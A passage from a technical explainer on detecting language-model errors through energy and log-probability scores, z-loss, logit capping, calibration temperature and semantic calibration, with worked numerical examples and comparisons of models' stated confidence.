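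*Spilled Energy in Large Language Models* (Minut, Dewidar and Masi, 2026) likewise calls logit confidence a weak baseline that degrades with instruction tuning, which is further training to follow requests. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets and found that access to a model's internals raised the best achievable results but did not guarantee an improvement. The detectors' ranking also varied by task and model.

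Some errors may be hard to detect with any of these scores. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) found that uncertainty-based detectors gave higher hallucination scores to answers that expressed uncertainty than to confident false ones.

### Z-loss and logit capping

Cross-entropy leaves the offset free, but developers of language models often add a restriction for numerical stability. *Output Embedding Centering* gives the example of eleven logits, one at 128.5 and ten at 128. If low-precision arithmetic rounds the first to 128, its probability falls from 14.2% to 9.1%, and errors of this size can disrupt training.

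A common remedy is z-loss, which penalises the square of the log-sum-exp:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\,(\log Z)^2, \qquad Z = \sum_v e^{z(v)}.$$

At $T = 1$, $\log Z$ is the negative energy, so the z-loss term pushes the energy of every piece of text towards zero. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on an openly documented language model, gives the weight $\lambda$ as 0.0001, so a log-sum-exp of 10 adds 0.01 to the loss. Cross-entropy does not constrain the logits' shared offset, so even this weak penalty can move it. The developers also found a stark difference between two implementations of z-loss, but it affected neither cross-entropy nor task performance.

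If z-loss worked perfectly, the log-sum-exp would be zero at every step and each logit would equal its log-probability. The ordinary energy score would then be the same for every answer. Semantic Energy would still vary, but it would wrongly penalise agreement, because it multiplies the average log-probability by a group's share of the samples, and log-probabilities are never positive. For example, if the token log-probabilities average −0.3, an answer that all five samples support would score −0.3, while one that only a single sample supports would score −0.06 and look more reliable.

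Real training only approximates this ideal, and no published study appears to have measured how much z-loss weakens energy scores. *Output Embedding Centering* measured training stability in models with up to 221 million parameters, but not error detection. Researchers could test the effect directly by training the same model with and without z-loss and comparing how well energy scores detect wrong answers.

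Logit capping applies the function $s \tanh(z/s)$ to the logits before softmax, with $s = 30$ in Gemma 2. Logits of 40 and 60 become 26.1 and 28.9, so a gap of 20 shrinks to less than 3. Rajwal and colleagues conjecture that this compression explains why average logits failed on Gemma 2. But the softmax receives the capped values, so capping also affects the log-probabilities, which they argue it leaves intact. Capping also cannot explain why Gemma 4 did worse with logits, since by their account that model lacks the same capping.

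Ma and colleagues acknowledge that logits resemble energies only because of indirect constraints, such as the network's starting weights and regularisation. Adding the same constant to all of an input's logits leaves the loss unchanged, although the paper describes the loss as invariant to the logits' scale.

Users of an open model can check whether the offset matters. They can compute the average logit of each answer, then subtract the log-sum-exp at every step to get the average log-probability. If the average log-probability separates right from wrong answers as well as the average logit does, the offset adds nothing useful. Subtracting each step's mean logit instead gives the same check as for image classifiers.

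### Training a reference level

Training can also give the offset a meaning. *ZeroPoint* (Marín, 2026) does this for a small text model that picks an option from a list, such as the right department for a customer's message. *ZeroPoint* adds the answer "no option fits" and fixes that answer's energy at zero for every input, so the energies can no longer all shift together.

The network gives each option $y$ a depth $a_y \geq 0$, which is its energy with the sign reversed. The probabilities are

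$$P(y) = \frac{e^{a_y/T} - 1}{e^b + \sum_j (e^{a_j/T} - 1)}, \qquad P(\text{none}) = \frac{e^b}{e^b + \sum_j (e^{a_j/T} - 1)},$$

where training sets both $T$ and $b$. Subtracting 1 ensures that an option with zero depth gets no probability, so adding irrelevant options does not dilute the "none" answer. In the released model, $T = 0.258$ and $b = 4.52$. If four unsuitable options each have a depth of 0.037, "none" gets 99.3%, whereas a softmax over the options alone would give each of them 25%. The model picks an option only if its depth exceeds about 1.17, and this threshold is the same for every input.

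Most of the benefit came from the training data, in which Marín removed the correct option from 30% of the lists, making "none" the right answer. Training an ordinary extra class on the same data produced as many correct decisions, and the fixed zero was only slightly better at separating lists with a suitable option from those without one. This agrees with the earlier results on outlier training, where the loss encouraged image classifiers to use the offset.

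### What an interface has to provide

Semantic Energy requires logits, which many commercial services do not return. Rajwal and colleagues could not compute either of their scores for GPT-5, so they prompted it for a ranking instead. Energy computed from log-probabilities is always zero, but services that return them still allow users to compute semantic entropy and average log-probability. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) combines uncertainty about tokens and meanings because the two fail in different cases.

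Temperature scaling also works with log-probabilities. Suppose a model gives the four options in a multiple-choice question probabilities of 90%, 6%, 3% and 1%. Raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and dividing by the sum of the results gives the scaled values, so at $T = 2$ the first option falls to 64.7%. The calculation needs the probabilities of all the options, and a service that lists only the most likely tokens may omit some of them.

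### Sampling temperature and calibration temperature

Most users know temperature as a setting that makes a model's text more or less varied. This sampling temperature, usually set by hand, divides the logits before the model picks each token. A calibration temperature is fitted to labelled data and changes only the probability reported for an answer. Using it for sampling would change the answers, and fitting it for calibration doesn't make it a good choice for sampling.

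Energy and temperature can appear in the same system. Li, Dai and Li used a temperature of 0.05 to generate the answer they wanted to check, then 0.8 to draw the samples for semantic entropy. Samples drawn at 0.05 would nearly always agree, even if the model's uncertainty was high. Semantic Energy uses the logits with a temperature of 1.

Raising the sampling temperature always makes a single token choice more uncertain, but Mattei and Loureiro show that it can make a whole text less varied. Suppose that at $T = 1$ the first token is A with a probability of 60% or B with 40%, and that ten equally likely continuations follow A but only one follows B. At $T = 0.5$, the probability of A is 69% and the entropy of the complete text is 2.21, using natural logarithms. Raising the temperature to 1 reduces the entropy to 2.05, because the model less often chooses A, the token with many continuations.

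This happens because the usual method applies the temperature separately at each step. Applying it to the probabilities of complete texts would avoid the problem, but would require summing over every possible text.

### Calibration after further training

Language models can be calibrated on next tokens or on the meaning of whole answers, which is called semantic calibration. Next-token calibration is the usual kind, with the next token as the class. In semantic calibration, if 80% of the answers sampled for a question mean "Ottawa", answers with that level of agreement should be right 80% of the time. A temperature fitted to next tokens does not guarantee semantic calibration.

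*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect semantic calibration after ordinary training with cross-entropy. This calibration should appear on familiar kinds of question if the network can predict, from the question alone, how its answers will be distributed over meanings. Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which the model writes out intermediate steps, can break this condition because the likely answer may become clear only after those steps. Reinforcement learning trains the model to earn a reward instead of minimising cross-entropy, so the theory gives no reason to expect calibration afterwards, though it doesn't rule calibration out. Mattei and Loureiro similarly summarise the evidence as showing that language models are fairly well calibrated after their initial training, and that both reinforcement learning and chain-of-thought reasoning put this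 calibration at risk.

It is less clear how well a fitted temperature corrects the problem. Mattei and Loureiro cite two 2024 studies that fitted temperatures to language models, but do not report how much this helped. For multiple-choice questions, the method is the same as for any classifier and should correct general overconfidence. It is harder to correct confidence in free-form answers when it is measured by the share of samples with the same meaning. If eight of ten samples agree and the other two share another meaning, a temperature of 2 lowers the confidence from 80% to 67%. If all ten agree, the confidence stays at 100% at any temperature, so scaling these shares cannot correct the unanimous false answers that Semantic Energy was meant to catch.

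Further training is an alternative. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) proposes reinforcement learning with two rewards, one for correct answers and one for making agreement between samples a better sign of correctness.

Where a service provides no probabilities, users can ask the model to state its confidence, but the same number may mean very different things in different models. Marín gave several commercial models 450 messages for which none of the listed options was right and let them choose "None of these". GPT-6.1 Sol chose a wrong option with a stated confidence of at least 90% in 26.0% of these cases, compared with 0.9% for Claude Opus 5.5. When 450 messages with a correct option were included, the two models made correct decisions at almost the same rate, 59.9% and 60.3% respectively. Users should therefore retest a confidence threshold that works for one model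 before using it with another.
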